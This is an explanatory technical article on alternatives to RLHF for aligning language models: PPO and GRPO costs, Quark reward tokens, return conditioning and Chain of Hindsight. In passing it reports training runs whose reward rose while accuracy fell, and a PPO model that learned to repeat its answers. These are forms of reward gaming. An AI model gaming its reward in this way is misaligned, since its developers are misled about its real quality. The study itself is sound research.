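# Aligning language models without reinforcement learning: control tokens, reward-filtered fine-tuning and direct preference losses

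## What does the reinforcement-learning step do, and why drop it?

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of documents to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it a better one, and was used to train ChatGPT and its early rivals. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model until the second network scores its answers highly. This last step takes a lot of computation and is prone to instability. Since 2022, researchers have proposed ways to keep the feedback but replace that step with something close to the model's original training.

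### From examples to a learned score

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and minimise

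$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

which simply raises the likelihood of the example answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate this with a student who wonders how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite apology with a new deadline.

A model trained by imitation, though, learns to write only about as well as its examples. People also often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. So the SFT model now produces two answers to each prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. The preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a *preference pair*. For the late assignment, the rejected answer might tell the student that professors just have to deal with it.

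To get from choices to scores, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in a form equivalent to

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

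where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 means that labellers pick the better answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

The *reward model* is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and its loss is

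$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's, hardest where the current scores have the order wrong.

The resulting score only roughly matches human judgement. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human judgements of summaries, and it agreed with the labellers on 71% of held-out comparisons. The Bradley-Terry assumption can also fail outright, because pooled preferences can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three individually consistent labellers who, by two votes to one, prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

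### The objective, and why ordinary gradients fail

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures this drift in nats. For each answer, take the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference; the KL divergence is the average natural log of this ratio over the policy's answers.

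The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its reference, the SFT model. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used $\beta = 0.02$ with rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so a policy that had moved 10 nats from its reference had 0.2 subtracted from its reward. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further in pursuit of a higher score, which is risky because the reward model was trained on answers like the SFT model's and is reliable only near them. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact mathematical solution, which direct preference optimisation exploits, but the usual approach has been to search for it by trial and error.

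The trainer can't simply follow the gradient of the average score, as it follows the gradient of the loss in SFT. The average runs over every possible answer, and with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than $10^{510}$ answers a hundred tokens long, so the trainer can only sample a few. Sampling a token is also a discrete choice. A small change to a parameter shifts the token's probability slightly, but the text either stays the same or jumps to another word, so there is no useful derivative from the score back through the text to the parameters.

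A *policy gradient* gets round this by differentiating the probabilities instead of the text. For the reward term,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The reinforcement-learning step samples answers, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Implementations commonly include the KL penalty in the score. SFT uses the same term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, but here the policy writes the answers and a score weights them. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that, with rewards of +1 and −1, the update amounts to fine-tuning on the good answers and unlearning the bad ones.

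### What PPO and GRPO add

The plain policy gradient is noisy. If every answer to a prompt scores between 5 and 6, each update raises the probability of the sampled answer, and only small differences in the size of the updates distinguish better answers from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from each score reduces this noise. The gradient is then weighted by the difference, called the *advantage*.

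Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, gets its baseline from another trained network. This *value network*, or critic, estimates from each partial answer what the finished answer will score, so every token can have its own advantage $\hat A_t$. PPO also limits how far a batch of samples can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises

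$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

Once a good token is more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as it was, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and throws out the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

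$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose 2 of 8 answers to a mathematics problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage. If all 8 answers are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

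GRPO spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, with a *verifier* (a program that checks whether the answer is correct) in place of a reward model. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers then largely gave up on value networks, and interest has only recently returned. Their comparison of more than 1,200 training runs found no overall winner. PPO usually did better when each update used few samples. On mathematics problems, once batches reached about a thousand answers, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its value network and matched the variants that relied on it less. A value network reduces noise but adds errors of its own, so it helps less when larger batches have already reduced the noise.

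### Where the training data comes from

Two distinctions run through everything that follows, and the literature often blurs them.

Data is *on-policy* if the current policy generated it. A GRPO run that samples a batch, takes one gradient step and discards the batch is on-policy. Most runs take several steps per batch to save time, so the later steps use answers from a slightly older policy, and the ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for this. Data is *off-policy* if an older or different model generated it. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, improved their summariser with 64,000 human judgements on summaries from other models.

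*Online* training collects and scores new answers as it goes, as PPO does in RLHF. *Offline* training works through a fixed dataset, as Rafailov and colleagues did when they applied their loss to existing human comparisons. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out, however, that an offline algorithm with a regularly refreshed dataset is in effect online.

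An online method can still be off-policy. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) developed Quark to rid models of toxic and repetitive text. It is online because it samples new answers in every round, and off-policy because the pool it trains on still holds answers from earlier rounds.

### What the step costs

Classic RLHF with PPO needs four networks during training, often all of similar size.

| Network | Job | Updated in training? | What makes it unnecessary |
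|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | Nothing |
| Reference model | Anchors the KL penalty | No | Setting $\beta$ to zero |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No | A verifier |
| Value network | Estimates the score partway through | Yes | GRPO |

Zhao and colleagues put PPO's parameter memory at four times that of the policy alone, and their own method's at the same as the policy's. Measured totals depend heavily on the set-up. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Santacroce and colleagues recorded 68 GB per GPU for PPO even with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the main weights frozen. Full PPO did not fit on their 80 GB cards, and they estimated it at about 220 GB by scaling up from a smaller model. They also put PPO's memory needs at more than three times those of SFT. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), standard PPO took 41.4 GB on each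 of eight GPUs, while a variant with three networks, only one of which was trained, took 27.5 GB.

Reinforcement learning is also slow because the model has to generate new answers during training. A network can process a finished answer in one parallel pass but must write a new one token by token, so the sequential part of the work grows with the length of the answer, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. In the LoRA runs by Santacroce and colleagues, each sample took 18.75 seconds, of which inference took 17.2 and updating the weights took the remaining 1.5. The training loop is also hard to parallelize. When PPO handles 512 prompts per batch, it must update the weights before it can generate the next 512 answers, whereas a method that samples everything from one fixed model can generate its whole training set at once.

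Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, have made this worse. *Seer* (2025) reports that sampling took 63% to 87% of the time in each iteration across three production workloads. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite figures from 70% to over 90% in their survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, but measured only 49% themselves on a workload with shorter answers.

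The third complaint is that the step is hard to tune. PPO has a clipping range, a KL coefficient (sometimes with its own schedule), separate learning rates for two networks and a setting for how much to rely on the value network. Bad results are easy to find. On questions from the StackExchange forums, the LoRA-PPO model of Santacroce and colleagues often learned to repeat its answers, and ended with a lower win rate than the SFT model it had started from, 49.4% against 51.7%. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on long mathematical reasoning, the value network could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones only near the end of the text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 on the paper's benchmarks before PPO and 44.1 after it. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 52.5 to 56.4, so PPO can help, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it will. GRPO does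 not remove the problem. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to such failures on small GPU budgets, describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

The memory argument against reinforcement learning has weakened considerably. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero and scored answers by rule, and a GRPO run with that setup needs only the policy, plus any copy the sampling software keeps. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but tone, helpfulness and harmlessness still require a reward model. The sampling-time argument has become stronger, partly because GRPO avoids a value network by sampling extra answers to every prompt. Wang and colleagues reached GRPO's peak performance 5.9 times faster with a method that needs one answer per prompt instead of eight, though that method uses a value network again.

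### What counts as dropping it

Researchers disagree about which methods count as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues train Quark with a standard language-modelling loss, a KL penalty and no value network, yet call it an "online, off-policy reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm". Xiong and colleagues call filtered fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own best answers, "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for training language models. Rafailov and colleagues describe their method as free of RL.

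If reinforcement learning means any procedure in which a model produces outputs, receives scores and learns from them, Quark and filtered fine-tuning both qualify, and filtered fine-tuning is even a form of policy gradient. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing what the methods require. Under it, dropping RL means updating the model with a likelihood-style loss, without a policy-gradient loop or a value network. PPO and GRPO then count as reinforcement learning, and the other three methods do not. Quark and filtered fine-tuning still repeatedly generate and score answers, so they avoid the second trained network and the delicate settings but not all of the sampling.

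The alternatives fall into three families. Control-token methods such as Quark label each text with a token for its quality, train on both good and bad text, and give the model the best label when generating text. Reward-filtered fine-tuning samples several answers to each prompt, keeps those with the highest scores and runs SFT on them. Direct preference losses use pairs of answers and raise the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. SLiC-HF does this with a ranking margin, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known of these methods, uses a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derive from the RLHF objective.

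## How can a reward be turned into a token that the model obeys?

Language models respond to cues in their input. If a prompt opens like an encyclopedia article, the model continues it like one, because that is how such articles continued in the training data. Control-token methods add another cue, a label for quality.

### From control codes to reward tokens

The labels came before the rewards. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model from scratch on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a *control code* for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. The loss is ordinary next-token likelihood with the code $c$ added to the input:

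$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

Given the words "A knife" and the Horror code, the model wrote about a scream and a spider. With the Reviews code, it wrote a satisfied customer's comment and a rating of 4.0. Users could also specify the star rating, which is close to asking for a particular reward. But a five-star rating only means that the review praises the product, and the review may still be badly written.

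In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) put the reward itself into the model's input. Their model learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from a fixed set of recorded attempts. During training, it learns to predict the recorded action at each step from the current state and the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward the attempt received from that step to its end. In use, the operator sets the return-to-go to the total reward they want and subtracts each reward as it arrives. When trained only on random walks on a graph, the model produced shortest paths when conditioned on the highest return.

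A language model that writes a single answer gets one score at the end, so return conditioning doesn't need to track a running total. Lu and colleagues' Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) combines this simpler form of return conditioning with CTRL's learned labels and a KL penalty adapted from PPO-based RLHF. Other methods put the score in the prompt as a number, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) did with an 8-billion-parameter model, or replace it with feedback in words.

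### Quark, step by step

Quark needs a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of prompts and a function that scores finished text. It adds $K$ new tokens, $r_1$ to $r_K$, to the vocabulary and then works in rounds.

1. Sample an answer to each prompt. In the first round the original model writes them, with no reward token.
2. Score the answers and add them to a pool, which also keeps everything from earlier rounds.
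3. Sort the whole pool by score and cut it into $K$ equal parts, or quantiles. Answers in the lowest quantile get the token $r_1$, and those in the highest get $r_K$.
4. Fine-tune the model on examples from all the quantiles, each with its token in front of the prompt.
5. Put $r_K$ in front of every prompt, sample new answers from the updated model, and go back to step 2.

The finished model also runs with $r_K$ in front of the prompt. Suppose $K = 5$ and scores run from 0 to 1. The first ten answers give each token two examples. After training, the model writes ten more answers under $r_5$. These answers score 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.77, 0.58 and 0.41. The pool now holds twenty answers, four for each token.

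| Token | Scores in the first pool | Scores in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| $r_5$ | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 |
| $r_4$ | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.90 |
| $r_3$ | 0.61, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 |
| $r_2$ | 0.38, 0.31 | 0.61, 0.58, 0.55, 0.41 |
| $r_1$ | 0.12, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.12, 0.05 |

The labels are relative. The answer that scored 0.93 is labeled $r_5$ in the first round and $r_4$ in the second, because the threshold for $r_5$ has risen to 0.96. The model follows the token imperfectly, so one of the new answers scored only 0.41. That answer goes into the pool as an example of $r_2$.

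In step 4, the trainer maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid r_k, x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid r_k, x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the part of the pool with token $r_k$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}$ averages over its prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The first term is SFT with a token added. It raises the likelihood of bad answers too, but only in the presence of their own tokens. A side effect is that the model also learns to write toxic text on request. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the embeddings of the low tokens before releasing a model.

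The second term keeps the model near its starting point, but it differs from the usual RLHF penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracted a penalty from PPO's reward based on the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled text, which is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. Quark compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of a pooled answer, so the trainer can compute each position's divergence exactly and differentiate it directly. Quark also reverses the order of the two distributions, so its penalty is largest when the policy assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the original model, while RLHF's is largest when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model.

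The exact penalty seems to be worth using, though the differences are small. In Lu and colleagues' toxicity tests, it gave a perplexity of 12.72, against 13.86 for a sampled estimate and 13.29 for no penalty. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, here GPT-2 XL, and lower is better. The rate of toxic output was 0.035 with the exact penalty, 0.038 with the sampled estimate and 0.031 with no penalty.

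### What the experiments found

Lu and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, so the results are dated. They trained it on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to draw out offensive continuations. The reward came from Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and $K$ was 5. Training took about 100 GPU-hours. They then sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 held-out prompts and counted how many prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. They repeated the test on creative-writing prompts, which the model had not seen in training.

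| Model | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Same chance, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 |

DExperts, which steers generation with an "expert" and an "anti-expert" language model, made the output much less fluent. Quark and PPO mostly avoided this.

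Quark's lead over PPO is less certain than it appears in the table. The Perspective API supplied both the reward and the final measurement, Lu and colleagues ran the PPO baseline themselves, and they used too few random seeds to estimate the spread. They also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. The raters found Quark's text less toxic than the original GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark at least matched PPO in these human comparisons. On the same prompts, the raters found each less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons, but they more often found Quark more fluent (28% against 18%) and more relevant to the prompt (22% against 14%). On creative writing, they also more often found Quark less toxic than PPO (15% against 8%).

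The sentiment results are similar. Lu and colleagues gave the model negative prompts and rewarded positive continuations, as judged by a sentiment classifier. Essentially none of GPT-2's continuations were positive, compared with 18.9% of CTRL's, 43.1% of PPO's and 46.6% of Quark's. When they instead rewarded negative continuations to positive prompts, Quark cut the share of positive continuations from 99.1% to 27.5%, and PPO cut it to 32.2%. Raters preferred Quark's sentiment to PPO's in both tests, by 16% to 6% and 37% to 21% respectively.

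Repetition was harder to reduce. Human raters gave Quark alone, trained with a reward for varied wording, an overall score of 2.77 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for a loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. The two together scored 3.87. If developers can write a differentiable loss for the behavior they want to avoid, a reward token is probably not the best first choice.

### Why the top token works like a filter

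Bayes' rule gives a good idea of what the top token does. Ignore the KL penalty for a moment and suppose that the model fits the pool perfectly. Let $\mathcal{D}(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of pooled answers to prompt $x$. Then

$$p(y \mid x, r_K) = \mathcal{D}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(r_K \mid x, y)}{P(r_K \mid x)}.$$

With a fixed scoring function, an answer is either in the top quantile or not, so $P(r_K \mid x, y)$ is 1 or 0. Conditioning on $r_K$ therefore gives every answer below the threshold zero probability and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by $1/P(r_K \mid x)$, which preserves their relative proportions. Running SFT on only the top $1/K$ of the pool targets exactly the same distribution.

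The formula also shows how far one round can move the model. The KL divergence between the filtered distribution and the pool is $-\ln P(r_K \mid x)$, so if a fifth of the answers to a prompt qualify, the model moves about 1.6 nats.

That fraction is $1/K$ only for the pool as a whole. Quark sorts the answers to all prompts together, so most of the training text for the top token comes from easy prompts, where nearly any answer scores well. Suppose 90% of the answers to a friendly question reach the top quantile, but only 1% of the answers to a hostile one. Under $r_K$, the answers to the friendly question move only about 0.1 nats. The answers to the hostile question would have to move 4.6 nats, and the model has almost no examples to learn this from. Ranking each answer only against others to the same prompt, as GRPO does, would solve this. But Quark's algorithm draws one answer per prompt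 in each round, so in the first round each answer has no others to be ranked against.

Even if the top token only imitates a filter, the bad answers can still be useful training data, partly because real models don't fit the pool perfectly. When Lu and colleagues trained on the best quantile alone, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model had overfitted to a small set of top answers.

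Chen and colleagues found that whether the Decision Transformer, which conditions on return, beats copying only the best data depends on how much data there is. On robot-control tasks with plenty of recordings, copying the top 10% of the data gave an average score of 56.7, and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. On the Atari game Breakout, with only 1% of the available recordings, copying the top 10% scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) argue on theoretical grounds that a conditional model can learn from every example but has to represent a different behaviour for every return, which may take a larger model.

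The results on mathematics are less encouraging. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 2 models on school-level word problems. They labelled each step of a solution good if at least half of the continuations sampled from it reached the right answer, and bad otherwise. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 45% of test problems when conditioned on the good label, compared with 41% after SFT, 46% for the best PPO run and 48% after repeated filtering and fine-tuning. Without a label in the input, the model often wrote the bad label itself and then continued with a valid step, so it had not learned what the labels meant. An equal mix of good and bad examples gave the worst results, and adding more good ones helped, which casts doubt on the idea that bad examples teach something useful.

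Giving a model a reward token doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. Reward tokens worked well for toxicity. At every stage of training, Lu and colleagues got steadily less toxic text as they moved from the lowest-reward token to the highest. Unlike toxicity, the validity of a reasoning step often isn't apparent from the surface of the text.

### Rewards that the pool does not contain

The formula is undefined for a reward that never occurs in the pool, because $P(r \mid x)$ is then zero. Quark has no token for a reward higher than any seen so far. Writing the reward as a number in the prompt would let a user ask for one, and this sometimes works. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked for returns above the best in the dataset and got them. But the training loss does not make such extrapolation reliable.

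Quark improves the model by repeating a cycle of sampling, sorting and training. Answers sampled under the top token vary, and some score above the old threshold, so the next sort sets a higher one. When Lu and colleagues drew all new samples from the original model instead of the updated one, the probability of a toxic continuation was 0.183, about five times as high as with the full method. Repeating the cycle brings back much of the sampling computation described earlier.

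Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a model conditioned on a return actually achieves it. Suppose an attempt takes $H$ steps and the user requests a return $f$. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of that return in the data, at least, from any starting point. Let $\epsilon$ bound the chance that an action has something other than its usual result. If the requested return is also reduced as rewards arrive, then with unlimited data and a perfect fit,

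$$\mathbb{E}[f] - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $J$ is the average return that the model achieves. This is good news for text. Appending a token always has the same effect, so with a fixed scorer $\epsilon$ is zero, and the model delivers what the user requests. The catch is $\alpha$, which has to be above zero for every prompt. Pooled quantiles can break this condition on hard prompts, since none of their answers may have reached the top.

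Even a positive $\alpha$ can be far too small to be useful. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a million is entirely right. The failed attempts contain many correct steps, but a token for the whole answer can't show which ones. The model also can't reliably join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another. Methods that estimate the value of intermediate states can do this, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that they performed much better on simulated mazes that required combining pieces of different routes.

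### When a high score is luck

The problem is worse when the score is noisy. Suppose answer A scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, while answer B always scores 0.7. B is better on average, but only A ever scores 1, so a model conditioned on a score of 1 always gives answer A and averages 0.3.

Quantiles reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the pool is half A and half B, with an average score of 0.5, and lucky A's make up 15% of it. With $K = 5$, the top fifth consists of the lucky A's and a few B's, so under the top token the model gives A three times out of four. Its average score is 0.40, below the untrained model's 0.5. A second round of equal size raises A's share of the top quantile to about 94%. With $K = 2$, the top half is mostly B's, and the average score rises to 0.58. When scores are noisy, finer quantiles thus select for lucky samples. Lu and colleagues found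 that more quantiles gave less toxic text, but their classifier was close to noise-free.

Plain filtering makes the same mistake, but a policy gradient avoids it, at least on average, because it also counts the 70% of cases where A scores nothing.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling game to show how a model asked for a given reward can copy lucky attempts. The game has one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles, one of which sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. If the data contains each action equally often, a third of the attempts that earn exactly 1 used that gamble. A model that copies these attempts averages −0.17, and more data doesn't help. The paper's trained Decision Transformer scored −0.02. The paper also proves that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached it gives no extra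 information about how the environment behaved. Winning a bet doesn't meet this condition, because a win reveals that the random outcome was favorable.

How much this matters for language models depends on the source of the score. A program that checks mathematics always gives the same answer the same score, whereas human ratings vary from one person to the next. Havrilla and colleagues suggest the program's consistency is partly why conditioning came close to PPO in their tests. In a long conversation, the outcome also depends on what the user happens to say, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where the problem should appear.

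To fix this, they group attempts in a way that doesn't depend on the environment's luck, label each attempt with its group's mean return, and condition the model on that label. This raised the score to the maximum of 1.0 in the gambling game and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

Robotics researchers now do something similar with the advantage (the score minus the expected score). In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model on demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts, with an extra input marking each action as better or worse than expected. Subtracting the expected score deals with the easy-prompt problem, because an action no longer gets a good label just for starting from a promising position. It also averages out luck later in the attempt. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled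 the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

The strength of the conditioning can also change after training. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) does this by raising the label's effect to a power:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s, \text{good})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

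Here a larger $\beta$ means a stronger push, unlike in the KL penalty. At $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary conditioning on the good label. With two possible actions, if the label raises the probability of one from 0.2 to 0.4, then $\beta = 2$ raises it to 0.64. The paper proves that, with accurate advantages, policies of this form improve on the reference. *ROVE* (2026) used the same kind of guidance for humanoid robots, and work on refining advantage labels continued with *ALIGN* (October 2026). Amin and colleagues had to train a value network to get their advantage labels, a part of PPO that Quark had avoided.

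## Can human feedback itself serve as the control signal?

Quark needs a function that scores text, and for most of what people value in an answer, that function has to be a reward model. But when a labeller picks the better of two summaries, that choice is easy to put into words. Chain of Hindsight trains directly on those words, without a learned score. Later methods brought back a classifier or rating model, but only to label large amounts of text in this way.

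### A bad answer and a good one in the same sequence

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) turns each human comparison into a single piece of text. A typical sequence has a question, the word "Bad:", the rejected answer, the word "Good:" and the preferred answer. Some templates put the good answer first, and some use longer phrases such as "a good summary is" and "a worse summary is". The labellers only choose between answers, and the templates supply the wording. To generate an answer with the finished model, the operator ends the prompt with "Good".

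The loss is ordinary next-token likelihood, but it covers only the answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoH}} = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_{<i}),$$

where $s$ is the whole sequence and $A$ is the set of positions that belong to an answer. The feedback phrases serve as context, and the model never learns to predict them, because that would interfere with its writing later.

The two answers in a pair are often very similar, so a model could predict the second one well by repeating most of the first. To discourage such copying, the trainer hides a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens. It also mixes in ordinary pretraining text so that the model keeps its general skills.

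The obvious alternative is to split each pair into two examples with one label each, which Liu and colleagues call conditional SFT. The model then learns $p(y_w \mid x, \text{Good})$ and $p(y_l \mid x, \text{Bad})$ separately. With the bad answer first, Chain of Hindsight instead learns

$$p(y_l \mid x, \text{Bad}) \quad\text{and}\quad p(y_w \mid x, \text{Bad}, y_l, \text{Good}),$$

so the rejected answer is in view while the model learns to write the preferred one. In principle, the model can learn what separates the two. There is a mismatch, though, because the prompt at use contains no bad answer. Only the templates that put the good answer first match that situation, and in those the good answer gets the same training signal as it would with a single label. Any advantage therefore has to carry over from sequences with a comparison to prompts without one.

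To test this, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on three public sets of human comparisons. They hired 75 raters to compare its output with the output of several baselines. The raters judged summaries of Reddit posts for accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average over these criteria, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

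| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: baseline preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: baseline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-J | 57.5% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| SFT on good answers | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Single-label training | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

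The result against single labels is more useful, since both methods learn from the same good and bad answers and differ mainly in how they arrange them. The result against PPO needs more caution. Liu and colleagues ran the PPO baseline themselves and say they tuned it for the best possible results, but PPO is easy to get wrong, as the StackExchange runs described earlier showed. On summaries, their PPO model trailed Chain of Hindsight by 14.5 points, barely better than plain SFT, which trailed by 15.8. A well-tuned PPO model should probably have had a clearer lead over SFT. They report neither the number of comparisons nor any error bars. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Chain of Hindsight beat one PPO run on a small model, but provides little evidence about RLHF in general.

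Simple feedback phrases provide most of the benefit. A version of Chain of Hindsight that used only the words "Good" and "Bad" beat PPO on summaries by 42.4% to 32.1%. When raters compared it directly with the version that used fuller phrases, they preferred the fuller phrases in 15.1% of cases and the two-word version in 10.6%, and called the other 74.3% ties. Model size mattered more than phrasing. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with SFT, and the advantage appeared only as the models grew.

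The format also teaches the model to improve on its own answers, which a single label can't do. When Liu and colleagues asked for a summary and then for a better one, the Chain of Hindsight model improved on its earlier attempts, while the PPO model did not. However, the training sequences are longer, since each one holds at least two answers.

### Labels from the start of training

Chain of Hindsight adds feedback to a model that has already been trained on a great deal of bad text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds it during pretraining instead. Its method, conditional training, splits every document into sentences, or lines for code. It rates each one with an automatic scorer and puts a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, depending on whether the rating passes a threshold. The model then learns to predict the labelled text in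 the usual way. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) presents this as one case of Bayesian conditioning on preferences.

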